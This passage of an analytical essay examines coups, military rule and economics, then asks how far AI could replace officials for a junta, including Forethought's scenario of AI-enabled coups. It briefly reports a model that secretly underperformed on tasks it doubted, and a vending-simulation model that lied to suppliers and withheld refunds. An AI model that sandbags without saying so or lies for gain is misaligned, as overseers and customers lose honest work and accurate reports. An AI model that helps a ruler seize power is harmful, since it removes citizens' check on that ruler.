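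The loss in democracies seems to come more from the overthrow of democracy than from the complexity of the economy. Democracies tend to be richer and better educated, and officers might find their economies harder to run, which would support Finer. But when Meyersson divided the same attempts by income, schooling or population instead, no group showed a statistically significant effect. This is only a weak test of Finer's argument, because even the richer half of these countries includes few advanced economies. Other researchers have reported that coups which bring in a new leader raise growth in poor countries and lower it in richer ones, which is closer to what Finer would have expected.

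After coups against democracies, investment and schooling fell, infant mortality rose, debts grew and economic crises became more frequent. Governments also spent less on everything except the armed forces. Meyersson found no increase in reform after these coups, and some reversal of financial reforms, although their supporters often say that officers can make painful reforms that elected politicians would avoid. Cuts in health or education spending usually reflect a government's priorities, which better administrators would not change.

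More recent studies also find losses, but their estimates differ. Grier, Grier and Moncrieff (2025), in *Uncertain Times*, estimate that five years after a successful coup, income per person is 10% to 12% lower than it would otherwise have been, with no sign of recovery by then. They attribute most of this to lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression. *Political Stability and Economic Prosperity* (2020), which uses coups in 180 countries to study political instability in general, estimates that growth is two to three percentage points lower during unstable periods.

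Aya and Tucker include failed coups. They compare coup cases with years without a coup, giving more weight to those in countries that resemble the coup cases in life expectancy, trade, population growth, natural resources and past coups. They estimate that a coup attempt lowers growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year and about 5 points in total over the next five years. Most of the loss comes from private consumption and investment.

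Successful coups did somewhat more damage than failed ones, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Officers do not take over the economy after a failed coup, so their lack of skill cannot explain the losses that follow one. The disruption of the attempt and the fear of another are more likely causes. Aya and Tucker also found somewhat larger losses in low-income countries than elsewhere, the opposite of what one would expect from Finer's argument, but this difference could also be due to chance.

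Foreign governments add to the damage by imposing financial sanctions. Coups without such sanctions were associated with growth 1.4 percentage points lower in the same year, compared with 4.3 points for coups with them. Part of the gap may arise because foreign governments punish the most violent or disruptive coups, which would have done more harm anyway. Even so, sanctions would hurt the economy under a junta however well it ran its ministries.

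The two studies have different results for democracies. Aya and Tucker found that the loss after five years was smaller in countries that had been democratic, while Meyersson found that the loss in democracies kept growing for at least a decade. The studies cover different periods and use different definitions of democracy. Aya and Tucker's estimate for this group is also imprecise because their data include few coups in democracies.

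None of these studies compares military governments with civilian ones. A coup counts as successful whether it leads to elections within a year or to decades of rule by one general. Aya and Tucker mention research by Christian Bjørnskov, covering 1950 to 2019, which links economic crises to coups that bring in an autocratic government, though such a government need not be military. Chacha and Powell cite older studies of many countries that did make this comparison and found that military regimes did no better than the civilian ones they replaced. That result undermines the claim that officers are good modernizers, but it does not show that they are worse than other rulers.

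### Why officers give up power

Military regimes tend to be short-lived, but they are forced from power less often than other dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues report that from 1946 to 2010 about 43% of military regimes fell to an insurgency, a popular uprising or an invasion, compared with 64% of dictatorships run by a dominant party and more than 90% of personalist ones, in which one man, whether a soldier or a civilian, holds power. The accompanying chart also counts coups as forced exits, so the 43% may include regimes that other soldiers overthrew.

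Democracy followed nearly 62% of military regimes, compared with less than 45% of dominant-party regimes and 36% of personalist ones. About 57% of military regimes ended without force, and nearly all of those gave way to democracy, so democracy can have followed only a small minority of those that ended by force. Officers also rarely tried to keep power through elections. Members of the military regime ran in only 19% of the elections that ended such regimes, while dominant parties and personalist rulers ran in about 80% of theirs.

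*What Do We Know About Democratization After Twenty Years?* (Geddes, 1999) argues that most officers care more about keeping the army united than about holding office. A divided army may end up fighting itself, and an officer on the losing side can lose his career or his life. An officer who leaves government with his colleagues still has a profession to return to. A party official or a dictator's friend usually has nothing comparable, so rival factions in regimes run by a party or a single ruler have more reason to stay in power together.

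Bargaining between military factions then resembles what game theorists call the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different activities. Suppose one faction wants to keep governing and the other wants to return to the barracks. The table gives invented payoffs, and the first number in each pair is the payoff to the faction that wants to keep governing.

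| | Barracks faction stays in government | Barracks faction withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Governing faction stays | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Governing faction withdraws | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Each faction would rather do what the other does than act alone, so the two stable outcomes are that both stay in government or both withdraw. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do. Suppose the governing faction believes the barracks faction will withdraw with probability *p*. The governing faction's expected payoff is 2*p* if it withdraws and 3(1 − *p*) if it stays, so it does better to withdraw once *p* is above 0.6. A respected general who publicly promises elections can therefore bring the whole army out of government, including officers who wanted to stay.

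Suppose, in the same game, that better economic management makes governing together worth one point more to each faction, so that the payoffs for staying become 4 and 3. The governing faction now withdraws only if *p* is above two-thirds, and the barracks faction is indifferent between staying together and leaving together. Leaving together is still stable, because neither faction wants to be in government alone. Good economic results would make a return to the barracks less likely if the officers had been arguing about the economy, but would have less effect if they were arguing over who should be the next president, as Argentina's services were in 1980.

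Geddes tested the broader theory on 163 authoritarian regimes in 94 countries and found preliminary support for it. The data leave out regimes that lasted less than three years, so they miss officers who give up power quickly, as Turkey's did in 1961. The theory does not apply to strongmen, who can decide alone.

Geddes reports that nearly all specialists think a poor economy makes authoritarian regimes more likely to collapse, and that most statistical studies support this. But a poor economy also makes democracies more likely to break down and elected leaders more likely to lose office. So a finding that juntas fall in recessions shows little about officers in particular.

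Governing well can also make it easier for officers to give up power. According to Geddes, the political scientist Felipe Agüero argues that officers who governed more effectively, as in Chile and Brazil, kept some influence over policy and protection from prosecution, while those who left in disgrace in Argentina and Greece had little to bargain with. Geddes thinks such advantages may not last long after the handover. Still, an officer who expects to avoid prison has less reason to hold on to power, so economic success does not always prolong military rule.

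### Trade, contracts and the return to elected government

Chacha and Powell tested more directly whether complex economies make officers leave power sooner. They argue that a coup does more harm in an economy that depends on trade, investment and enforceable contracts, partly because it frightens investors, and that officers are less able to manage such an economy. They therefore expect officers who recognize this to hand over power quickly.

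The study covers 148 country-years between 1950 and 2010 in which a coup overthrew an authoritarian government. In about 18% of them, the country was a democracy three years later. The main model estimates how the chance of democracy varied with an economic measure from the year before the coup. It adjusts for income per person, the length of authoritarian rule, whether the previous ruler was a soldier, the number of democracies nearby, and whether the coup happened during the Cold War.

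A country's position on most of the economic measures made a large difference to its predicted chance of democracy. Moving from the 20th percentile (the level a fifth of cases fall below) to the 80th (the level a fifth exceed) raised that chance as follows.

| Measure | At the 20th percentile | At the 80th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Total trade | 9% | 45% |
| Money held through banks and similar institutions | 12% | 29% |
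| Use of life insurance contracts | 7.4% | over 90% |
| Economic complexity (the range of goods a country can make and export) | 8.6% | 43% |

Neither private investment per person nor income per person was statistically significant in the main models. For three of the four measures in the table, the predicted chance of democracy was below one half even at the higher level. Complex economies may have made a handover more likely, but most coups in them still did not lead to lasting democracy.

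The complexity result is the closest to Finer's argument, but it comes from only 60 coups in 34 countries, and 16 of those coups led to democracy. It was only weakly significant when Chacha and Powell corrected for the small number of transitions. The life insurance figure looks too large to take literally. It implies that democracy is almost certain at the 80th percentile, though the model includes only 104 coups and 21 transitions.

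The trade figure has a different weakness. Chacha and Powell write about dependence on trade, but they measure the total value of imports and exports rather than their share of national output. By that measure, a large country with a fairly closed economy can appear more dependent on trade than a small country that relies on exports. Judging by the model's coefficient, the two levels of trade differ by a factor of roughly a hundred, and much of that probably reflects the size of the economies. Trade and pressure on coup leaders to hold elections also both grew over the decades, but the model adjusts for time only by separating the Cold War from later years.

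Chacha and Powell measure democratization, which is a narrower outcome than the army giving up power. Mauritania's officers overthrew a dictator in 2005 and held an election in 2007, but soldiers removed the winner in 2008, so the case does not count. A handover to a civilian dictator does not count either. The main sample excludes coups against democracies, such as those in Chile in 1973 and Turkey in 1980, though additional tests include them.

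More importantly for the competence deterrent, none of the measures records how well officers can administer, so an army whose colonels all had economics degrees would get the same score as one whose colonels had none. The findings fit the idea that officers leave because they govern badly, but they fit several other explanations just as well. Countries that trade heavily have more to lose from sanctions, and countries with many savers and policyholders may have a larger middle class that wants elections. Either could produce the same results even if the officers were able to run the economy.

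### Income and the risk of a coup

The main evidence that economic development deters coups is that coups are more common in poor countries. Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, examined 121 countries from 1950 to 1982 and found that poverty significantly raised the chance that a coup would overthrow the government. Each coup also made another more likely, a pattern they called the coup trap. They found little evidence that coups slowed growth, perhaps because they did not study coups against democracies separately, and Meyersson later did.

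The Globalist, citing a "classic study" that appears to be this one, reports that each doubling of income per person lowers the chance of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. If the effect is the same at every level of income, a country eight times as rich as another (three doublings) would have between about 3% (0.3³) and 22% (0.6³) of the poorer country's risk of a successful coup.

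That relationship is strong, but it does not hold in every comparison. *Citizens, Autocrats, and Plotters* finds that among autocracies, income has only a weak effect and recent recessions matter much more. If that is right, much of the apparent protection from income may come from rich countries usually being democracies. Researchers also disagree about recent growth. Krishnarajan's early draft *Economic growth and coup attempts* found that slow growth had a significant effect on coup attempts after the Cold War but not during it.

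Wealth could also attract plotters, because the government of a rich country has more money to spend. According to the political science site Good Authority, both temporary and lasting slumps make a coup easier, but only a lasting one reduces what the winners can expect to gain. If plotters have more to gain in a rich state and officers still rarely try to seize one, the officers must expect to fail or to lose something else they value.

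In a companion study, *Investing in Stability* (2016), Powell and Chacha looked at whether economic ties prevent coups. As Chacha and Powell summarize it, coups were less likely in countries with more trade, more foreign investment, more reliance on enforceable contracts and closer ties to the rest of the world. They suggest that people with more to lose look for less disruptive ways to settle political disputes. If so, the losses a coup itself causes deter officers, and a capable administration would reduce those losses only partly.

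### Other reasons why rich countries have few coups

The stability of rich democracies may explain much of the pattern. Geddes describes work by Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi, who found that countries become democratic for many reasons, but democracy tends to survive once a country passes a certain level of income. Nobody knows exactly why. One possible reason is the barrier Finer thought most important, a general belief that soldiers have no right to govern. Citizens of rich countries may also be reluctant to risk their prosperity in a violent change of government.

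Armies in rich countries may also have less political power. LSE's *Can we predict which countries are most at risk of a coup*, a student project covering 150 countries over four decades, found that the military's existing influence in government was the best predictor of coup risk, more than six times as important as the next factor. Officers who already sit in cabinets have better opportunities to seize power and more practice in using it. But a country with recent coups will often have officers in its government, so this measure may partly reflect earlier coups. Past coups also affect risk through the coup trap, since plotters in a country that has avoided coups for decades have no recent example to follow.

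Conflicts over wealth may also be less likely to lead to coups in rich countries. *Policy Change and Coups* (2015) argues that when a government changes policy sharply, elites who stand to lose may turn to a coup. The risk is greater where wealth is very unequal or where owners cannot easily move their assets to another use. The owner of a copper mine cannot turn it into something else before the government takes it, whereas someone with a diversified portfolio can sell. Many advanced economies have more owners who can easily move their assets.

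Foreign reactions to coups have changed. The African Union and other international organizations have adopted rules to punish unconstitutional seizures of power. Chacha and Powell discuss these rules and research that attributes some of the decline in coups since the Cold War to them. The rules cannot explain why coups were already rare in rich countries in the 1960s, but they may discourage officers now.

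Officers may also hold back from a coup because they fear it would split the army, the same reason Geddes gives for their leaving office. This fear could deter them even if they would govern well. It could arise at any level of income, but it may be a stronger deterrent where many officers believe in civilian rule and would resist a coup.

To test the competence deterrent directly, researchers would need to measure officers' economic skills, or their access to people with such skills. They could then check whether armies with more of either seized power more often than other armies in equally rich countries. Brazil is a suggestive case because courses at its Higher War College may have given officers the confidence to govern. But Brazil was also in a political and economic crisis when the army seized power in 1964, and one case isn't enough to tell which mattered more.

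## How far AI can replace civil servants, economic advisers and managers

Brazil's and Chile's officers found their economists through contacts built over years, and they relied on the clerks and managers already in place. AI systems might do both kinds of work for any army that controlled the computers. How much this would help depends on how much of the work the systems can do, which differs a good deal between assessing a tax, setting an interest rate and running a railway.

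### The claim that a ruler could replace everyone

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the boldest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organization Forethought. Even dictators, they note, need soldiers to supply force, civil servants to carry out orders, and a large workforce to produce wealth. Because any of these people can refuse, power stays spread through society. Sufficiently advanced AI, they argue, would let a leader replace them with systems loyal to that leader alone. Strikes might then achieve little, and the leader could eventually replace even the allies who had helped in the coup.

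By Finer's reasoning, an army that depended on no civilians at all would not have the weakness he described, however complex the economy.

The claim assumes AI far beyond anything that existed in April 2025, when Forethought published it. The systems it describes surpass top human experts in public administration, strategic planning and several other fields. They also control robots that can replace soldiers and labourers. The report cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run and that mass production could bring this below $1. It also estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or even billions of copies of a system as efficient as the human brain.

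Davidson and his colleagues expect strong pressure for government AI to follow the law, and do not think such systems would be loyal to a leader by default. They worry that leaders will push for personal loyalty anyway, that nobody will be able to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree about the law, and that a war or another emergency will rush the decision. In one of their scenarios, a popular president orders AI systems throughout the executive branch to put presidential directives first, and the courts allow it despite a wave of resignations. AI systems may also be less obedient than they appear, since OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models sometimes did worse work without saying so when it had ethical doubts about a task.

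A junta would need much less from AI than Forethought describes, because it already has soldiers and its AI would only have to be about as good as the officials it replaced. The present record of AI in government is therefore relevant, even though no current system meets Forethought's description. But an army's dependence on civilians does not fall in proportion to the number it employs. If AI did nine-tenths of a tax office's work but the remaining tenth was essential, the people who did that tenth could still shut the office down.

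### From a tax return to a seized bank account

Tax collection is a useful example because every government needs it and it has several distinct stages. The table shows what current AI can do at each stage, and which legal powers and people that stage also needs.

| Stage | What AI can do now | Legal authority | People on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Read forms; match tax returns with reports from employers and banks | Power to demand information | Checking cash sales, stock and buildings |
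| Decision | Score returns for risk; calculate the tax due; draft a notice | Power to fix what somebody owes | Establishing facts that nobody has written down |
| Appeal | Summarize the file; find similar cases; draft a reply | Power to overturn the decision | Hearing the taxpayer and any witnesses |
| Enforcement | Trace assets; prepare an order to freeze an account | Power to take property | Searching premises; seizing goods |

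The best public account of AI in a tax office comes from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) counts 126 uses of AI at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, in June 2025. The IRS had reported 10 three years earlier. Seventy-seven of the 126 were still in development, including all four tools for extracting data from scanned paper forms. The IRS was also building tools to rewrite its old software, some of it written in a 60-year-old programming language.

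AI has improved greatly since that count, so the count is weak evidence of what AI can do with tax records today. It is better evidence of how long a large office takes to start using a new tool.

At the IRS, a model usually gives each return a risk score or recommends an audit, and an official then decides whether to go ahead. GAO found only two uses in which software made a decision without human review. One decides whether to clear taxpayers whose accounts the IRS had flagged for possible identity theft. The other holds back a refund when a return looks fraudulent, until an employee decides whether to pay it. In late 2025, the IRS began introducing AI agents, which carry out a series of steps by themselves. According to Axios' *IRS deploys AI agents* (2025), they summarize and search case files, and their supplier, Salesforce, does not favour letting AI process tax returns without human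 review.

These limits are partly legal and political. Officials in a democracy have to answer for their decisions, and companies that sell to governments do not want to be blamed for a wrongful tax bill. A junta that ruled by decree could quickly abolish human review. Human review of most decisions in Washington is therefore weak evidence that AI could not make them.

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of monarchies, plans to go further. In April 2026 its cabinet said that it would move half of government sectors, services and operations to AI agents within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making". Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* adds that the government will judge ministers partly on how fast they adopt the technology. Gokulan's *UAE's next AI leap*, a Gulf News report, says that the cabinet approved a detailed strategy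 in November, and that the first 17 partners joined a shared platform for supplying AI to ministries. The strategy aims to cut the time government operations take by at least half.

The Emirates have so far announced targets but no results. The government also plans to train 80,000 federal employees to use AI, so it is keeping its officials even under this unusually ambitious programme, which no opposition party could block. It may need fewer of them later.

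### Errors and appeals

Benefit payments provide better evidence on speed and accuracy, because the US Department of Veterans Affairs has published figures for both. The department uses its Automated Decision Support system to help process veterans' claims. FedTech's *The AI Use That’s Producing Results for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the system helped cut average processing time from 141 days to 81. The backlog fell below 100,000 claims for the first time since 2020.

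The department said it got 94% of individual issues right, but its accuracy for whole claims was only 83%. One would expect a gap of that size if a typical claim raised about three issues and one mistake made the whole claim wrong (0.94³ = 0.83). The figures do not separate the software's mistakes from the staff's, but they show why a process with many steps needs a very low error rate at each step, whether software or staff carry it out.

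Appeals are the usual way to find the mistakes that get through. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists legal and political challenges to automated benefit decisions in several countries, many of them successful. Michigan paid $20 million over a system that had wrongly accused unemployed people of fraud, and the Dutch government resigned in 2021 over its treatment of parents who had claimed childcare benefits. The largest sum the paper lists is $2.4 billion, for an Australian scheme known as Robodebt.

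Robodebt took a person's income for the year from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned $26,000 between July and December, then lost her job and lived on benefits until June. The software would record her as earning $1,000 every fortnight of the year, so she would appear to have hidden wages while claiming benefits, and the scheme would send her a bill. The software did the arithmetic correctly. Government lawyers had warned before the scheme began that averaging income this way was unlawful without a change in the law, but ministers and senior officials went ahead.

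More capable AI would not necessarily have prevented this, since the government already had good advice and ignored it. A military government could ignore such advice more easily and could also close the tribunals, which would save work but leave it hearing less about its own mistakes.

Some decisions also depend on facts that are hard to find in a file. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a test at a large Canadian child welfare agency. Language models could trace themes through a family's records but could not reliably identify which notes were relevant to the agency's goals for the family. They did worse on complicated cases, where social workers rely heavily on their own judgement. Newer models would probably read the notes better, but they would still lack anything the social worker saw in the home and did not write down.

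Automation may also increase the number of appeals, because the public can use AI too. *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) examines what happens when AI agents swamp public offices with requests. Appealing a tax bill used to take a taxpayer an evening of paperwork, which discouraged many people with weak cases. If an agent can write the appeal in a minute, the tax office may need AI to handle the volume.

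### Enforcement, and what soldiers could do

At the enforcement stage, AI can increase the need for staff. One IRS official told GAO that the agency might never use a model it had built to choose returns for audit, because it might no longer have enough people to do the audits. Officials also warned that fewer audits would mean less data on which returns were wrong, which the agency needs to keep its models up to date.

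How much enforcement requires staff depends on how people hold their wealth. A government can freeze a bank account electronically, and in a rich country most wealth is recorded on computers. But it has to send someone to deal with cash businesses and goods in warehouses.

An army has an advantage over a civilian government here. It is short of accountants, but it has thousands of disciplined young people who can go to a warehouse and count crates, which an AI system cannot do. The system could tell them what to look for and check their counts against the company's accounts. This would not replace an experienced auditor who knows when a manager is lying, but it might be enough to collect the simpler taxes.

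### A tax agency that lost a quarter of its staff

The IRS is an unintended, rough test of how well an agency can manage with fewer people and more AI. It lost more than a quarter of its workforce in 2025. Its chief executive, Frank Bisignano, accepts that staffing fell from about 100,000 to 72,000 but denies there is a shortage. In Fox Business' *IRS CEO addresses staffing concerns*, he credits technology and points to a successful tax season as evidence.

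However, Heckman (2026), in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*, reports that the IRS still hired more than 4,000 people in 2026, and its total workforce stayed mostly unchanged because others were leaving. If AI could already do the work of the people who left, the agency would have less reason to replace them, though some of the new employees may have different skills.

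Bisignano told senators in April that enforcement revenue had risen by 12%, although the enforcement division had lost over 30% of its workers. The increase does not necessarily show that automation made up for the lost workers. Bloomberg Government's *IRS CEO Promises Audits of Wealthy as Democrats Slam Worker Cuts* (2026) notes that audits can take from several months to years, so much of the money probably came from cases that staff began before the cuts. Five cases alone brought in about $2 billion. If the cuts have damaged enforcement, the effect on revenue may not appear until 2027 or later.

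The cuts also slowed the adoption of AI. The agency's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. A team under the chief technology officer lost half its staff and stopped supporting 10 of its 11 AI projects. About 80% of the agency's AI uses involved outside contractors, and the office that manages contracts lost over 40% of its staff in two months.

A junta that dismissed officials, or drove them to resign, could find itself in the same position. To replace the old systems, it would need people who knew them, and those people might be among the first to go. The problem is probably less serious than it was in 2025, because AI agents can now do more of the technical work, including reading and rewriting old code, but they cannot recover an arrangement that only a departed official knew about.

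### Economic advice

An economic adviser's work suits AI well because nearly all of it is reading, calculating and writing. OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) tests AI on realistic professional tasks from 44 occupations in nine sectors, including government. Experienced people from each occupation compared the AI's work with a human professional's, without knowing which was which. When OpenAI released the test in September 2025, the best model matched or beat the human in just under half of the comparisons. By December a newer model had reached 71%, and developers have released considerably stronger models since.

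The test gives the AI a clear assignment and the documents it needs, whereas a finance minister's staff often have to work out what the problem is. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) argues more broadly that existing tests of AI agents do not measure what public bodies need. High scores on professional tasks therefore do not show that AI could run a ministry's policy staff unaided.

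They do suggest that a junta could get competent technical advice almost at once. A current AI system could have calculated in seconds how overvalued the tablita was making Argentina's peso, and explained the problem in plain language, as often as needed, to a general with no training in economics. That might have helped Viola, who reportedly understood only one of the economists around him. But Argentina's economists knew how to do the calculation too. They disagreed about how quickly inflation would fall, and different AI systems might also disagree.

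### Setting an interest rate

A central bank's decision on interest rates needs even less physical work than a tax assessment. Staff collect data and forecast inflation, a committee discusses the options and votes, and the bank changes the rate it pays or charges commercial banks.

AI already helps at the beginning of this process. *When central banks use AI, who is accountable?* (Mustacchi, 2026) describes how the European Central Bank uses it to collect, clean and analyse data. *FOMC In Silico* (Kazinnik and Sinclair, 2026) tries to simulate the committee that sets American interest rates, using AI agents that each play one member. The agents received the economic data available at the time, including conditions in each member's district. The simulation covered 218 meetings from 2000 to June 2026.

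In 91% of meetings, the simulated committee correctly predicted whether the real one would raise, cut or hold the rate. Its average error was 0.083 percentage points. It did about as well on meetings held after the model's training data ended, so its accuracy probably didn't come just from having the results in that data.

This is impressive, but the task is easier than it sounds. Someone who always predicted "no change" would have been right for roughly two-thirds of the committee's meetings in those years. In an earlier draft, Kazinnik and Sinclair also compared the AI agents with a much simpler statistical model of voting. For the July 2025 meeting, the agents arrived at a rate of 4.42% and the simple model at 4.38%, both within the range the real committee chose.

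The simulation measures how well AI predicts the committee's decisions, and the committee can be wrong. A system that had copied the Federal Reserve perfectly in 2021 would have kept rates near zero while inflation rose sharply. The study also covers a bank with reliable data and a long record of independence. A junta would be asking for advice in a crisis, often after years of bad policy, and would have few comparable cases to check the advice against.

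Once somebody has authorized a rate, software could carry out the decision with little help, but people would still have to decide who should bear the cost. In a presentation of their research, Kazinnik and Sinclair stress that central banks make decisions through persuasion, dissent and communication as well as by responding to data. Mustacchi asks who remains accountable for a judgement when AI has shaped the information behind it. Even juntas, which do not answer to voters, have often needed somebody to blame. Pinochet dismissed de Castro as Chile's economy collapsed, and Turkey's generals dismissed Özal after the brokers failed, but replacing a piece of software is unlikely to placate angry savers.

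### Running a state enterprise

The manager of a railway or an oil company must plan purchases, set prices, deal with suppliers, assign staff and keep equipment working. AI can help with all of these tasks. The longest experiments have tested whether it can keep a small business running without someone correcting it at every step.

In *Project Vend* (2025), the AI company Anthropic and the testing firm Andon Labs let one of Anthropic's Claude models run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and wrote to suppliers, while people filled the shelves. The shop lost money, and the model sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them and gave discounts to customers who talked it into them.

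Anthropic later repeated the experiment with newer models and better tools, and by the end of 2025 the shop was mostly making a profit. Much of the improvement came from ordinary office procedures, such as requiring the system to check costs and delivery times before it quoted a price. Employees could still mislead it. At one point it was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a fixed price months in advance, which a 1958 US law forbids.

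Andon Labs also tests models in a simulation called Vending-Bench, in which each model runs a vending machine business that starts with $500. In the first edition, from February 2025, the best model finished with about $2,200 on average, while the one person who tried it finished with $844. The model was erratic, and in its worst run it finished with less than it started with. In a revised edition that lasts a simulated year, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged about $8,000 in February 2026. Its instructions were to maximize its bank balance, and it lied to suppliers and failed to pay some refunds it had promised customers.

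These experiments ran between February 2025 and February 2026 with older models than today's, and results are clearly improving. But a vending machine is a very small business. A national railway has thousands of employees and equipment that wears out, and a mistake on it can kill people. AI could draw up its timetable and order its spare parts, but people will have to replace the track until robots improve a great deal. An army's engineers could do some of that work, but they could not maintain a whole country's railways, refineries and power lines for long, because they would run out of people in the way Janowitz described.

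Better management does not help when a firm's purpose is not profit, as with Argentina's state firms and many of Egypt's military companies. An AI manager in such a firm would probably recommend selling much of it, and the generals would reject the advice.

### Why faster office work may not mean faster government

Software companies have adopted AI faster than most governments, so their experience gives some idea of what happens when AI speeds up one part of a process. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Writing code is only part of making a product, since somebody also has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and persuade people to use the product.

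The same thing could happen in a ministry. Suppose a disputed tax case takes 60 hours of office work and 40 hours of visits and hearings. If AI makes the office work ten times faster, it takes 6 hours and the whole case takes 46, so the ministry can handle a little over twice as many cases in the same total hours. Making the office work a hundred times faster would add little more, because the 40 hours of visits and hearings would remain.

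In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that even with superhuman AI advisers, the speed of human thought and the fixed schedules of institutions will delay important decisions at the top. As an example, they mention that American regulators held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

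A junta could abolish the notice period more easily than it could speed up its own deliberations. If AI had given Argentina's divided junta a complete economic plan every morning, the officers would still have had to agree on which one to adopt.

A junta could avoid this delay by letting AI make the decisions itself, and it might do so for routine matters. But it would then give up some of the control it seized power to get. Officers who insisted on approving every important choice would keep control but lose much of AI's advantage in speed.

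### Forecasts of full automation

Current systems can do a large share of the office work in all three areas, but much less of the physical work. People disagree sharply about how long this will remain true.

Some of the shortest forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a group best known for its "AI 2027" scenario. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the forecasters all think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slow its development. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who until recently expected a longer wait, wrote that month that AI would match the best experts in every field by 2030.

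The researcher Ege Erdil expects a slower transition. In a debate on Patel's podcast on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that a rapid, self-reinforcing burst of AI progress would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median estimate for full automation was 2040.

The forecasts differ partly because they predict different events. AI could outperform every expert in 2028 and still leave most physical work to people for another decade, because the robots to do it would still have to be built. Full automation more closely matches Forethought's scenario of a ruler who needs nobody. A junta that wanted to replace only the staff of a finance ministry could do that much sooner, and on the shorter forecasts it might have capable enough systems within about a year.

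It would also need those systems working inside the ministry, connected to the tax records and the payment system. A government that had already moved half its services to AI agents, as the United Arab Emirates intends to do by 2028, would have done most of this work before any coup. In a country whose tax office had only begun using software to read scanned forms, officers who seized power would have to keep the existing staff, at least until they had installed more capable systems.

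## Information and disputes inside a government run with AI

Suppose the officers inherit AI systems that are already connected to the tax records and the payment system and can do the work of officials and economists well. The officers could still govern badly if the systems worked from false or missing information, or if the officers could not agree on what they wanted.

### Hayek on scattered knowledge

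The best-known argument about information is the economist Friedrich Hayek's reply to colleagues who thought a planning board could direct a whole economy. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that a board of well-chosen experts might have the best scientific knowledge. But he thought an economy depends just as much on knowing that a machine is idle, that a steamer is about to sail half empty, or that a worker has a skill nobody is using. Millions of people each have a little of this knowledge, and much of it is soon out of date.

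Hayek argued that statistics cannot convey local knowledge, because whoever compiles them has to lump together things that differ in place and quality. A ministry may know that the country has 10,000 tonnes of steel in stock without knowing that half of it is the wrong grade for the factory that needs it.

Prices convey some of what statistics leave out. If a tin mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises and people who use it start to economize. They do not need to know the reason, and nobody has to give an order.

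Most of the military governments described so far left most firms in private hands, so they got this information from prices wherever they let prices move. They lost it where they fixed a price, as Argentina did with the tablita, which kept dollars cheap while the central bank was running out of them. Hayek's argument therefore applies mainly to what a junta controls directly, such as state enterprises, price controls and bank lending.

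### How much of this knowledge AI can collect

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) reply that AI weakens Hayek's argument in two ways. It turns knowledge that used to exist only in people's heads into records that can be copied, and it lets a central office process far more of those records. For example, a shopkeeper once knew better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but Walmart's head office can now learn such things from its sales data.

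Their model has a headquarters and a number of local managers, *N*, each running one asset such as a shop. Headquarters can keep track of only *K* of the assets. Coordinating an asset with the others multiplies the return on a manager's effort by λ, and a manager working alone can get a fraction α of the uncoordinated return. If the managers' knowledge can be transferred, central ownership is sure to produce more when

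λ > (*N* ÷ *K*) × (1 + α(*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* − 1)).

With 100 factories and α equal to one half, if headquarters can track only 10 of them, coordination has to make effort about 15 times as productive before central ownership is sure to do better than local ownership. If AI lets headquarters track all 100, the figure falls to about 1.5. But if the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, local ownership, which Hayek favoured, does better in the model.

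It is unclear how much of the knowledge that people can't put into words can be transferred to AI. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* describes a bank manager who judges a borrower from many small cues she could not list. The essay also acknowledges that people once said driving depended on this kind of knowledge, and cars now drive themselves. A coup followed by a bank run is rare, and Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect people to keep an advantage longest in rare situations, where there are few past cases to learn from.

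Central control may also reduce the supply of local knowledge. In the model, managers who own their assets have more reason to learn about their customers because they keep more of the gain. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a related problem in which people who rely on AI recommendations make less effort to find things out, and so add less to the knowledge everybody shares. Acemoglu (2023) points out that Hayek credited markets with producing new information as well as passing it on. For example, a new product has no market price for a computer to collect until someone tries to sell it.

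In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a published reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Goldfarb doubts that a model of the firm can support conclusions about command economies. He adds that AI could equally give small firms the expertise that only a head office used to have. His doubt matters here because Walmart buys at market prices and loses customers when it guesses wrong, while a state shipyard whose only customer is the navy gets no such correction. AI could probably help a junta run a chain of state shops, but it would be much less help in deciding whether the country needs the shipyard.

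### Why officials report falsely

Hayek wrote about knowledge that is hard to pass on. In a dictatorship, people may also be afraid to pass on knowledge that they could share.

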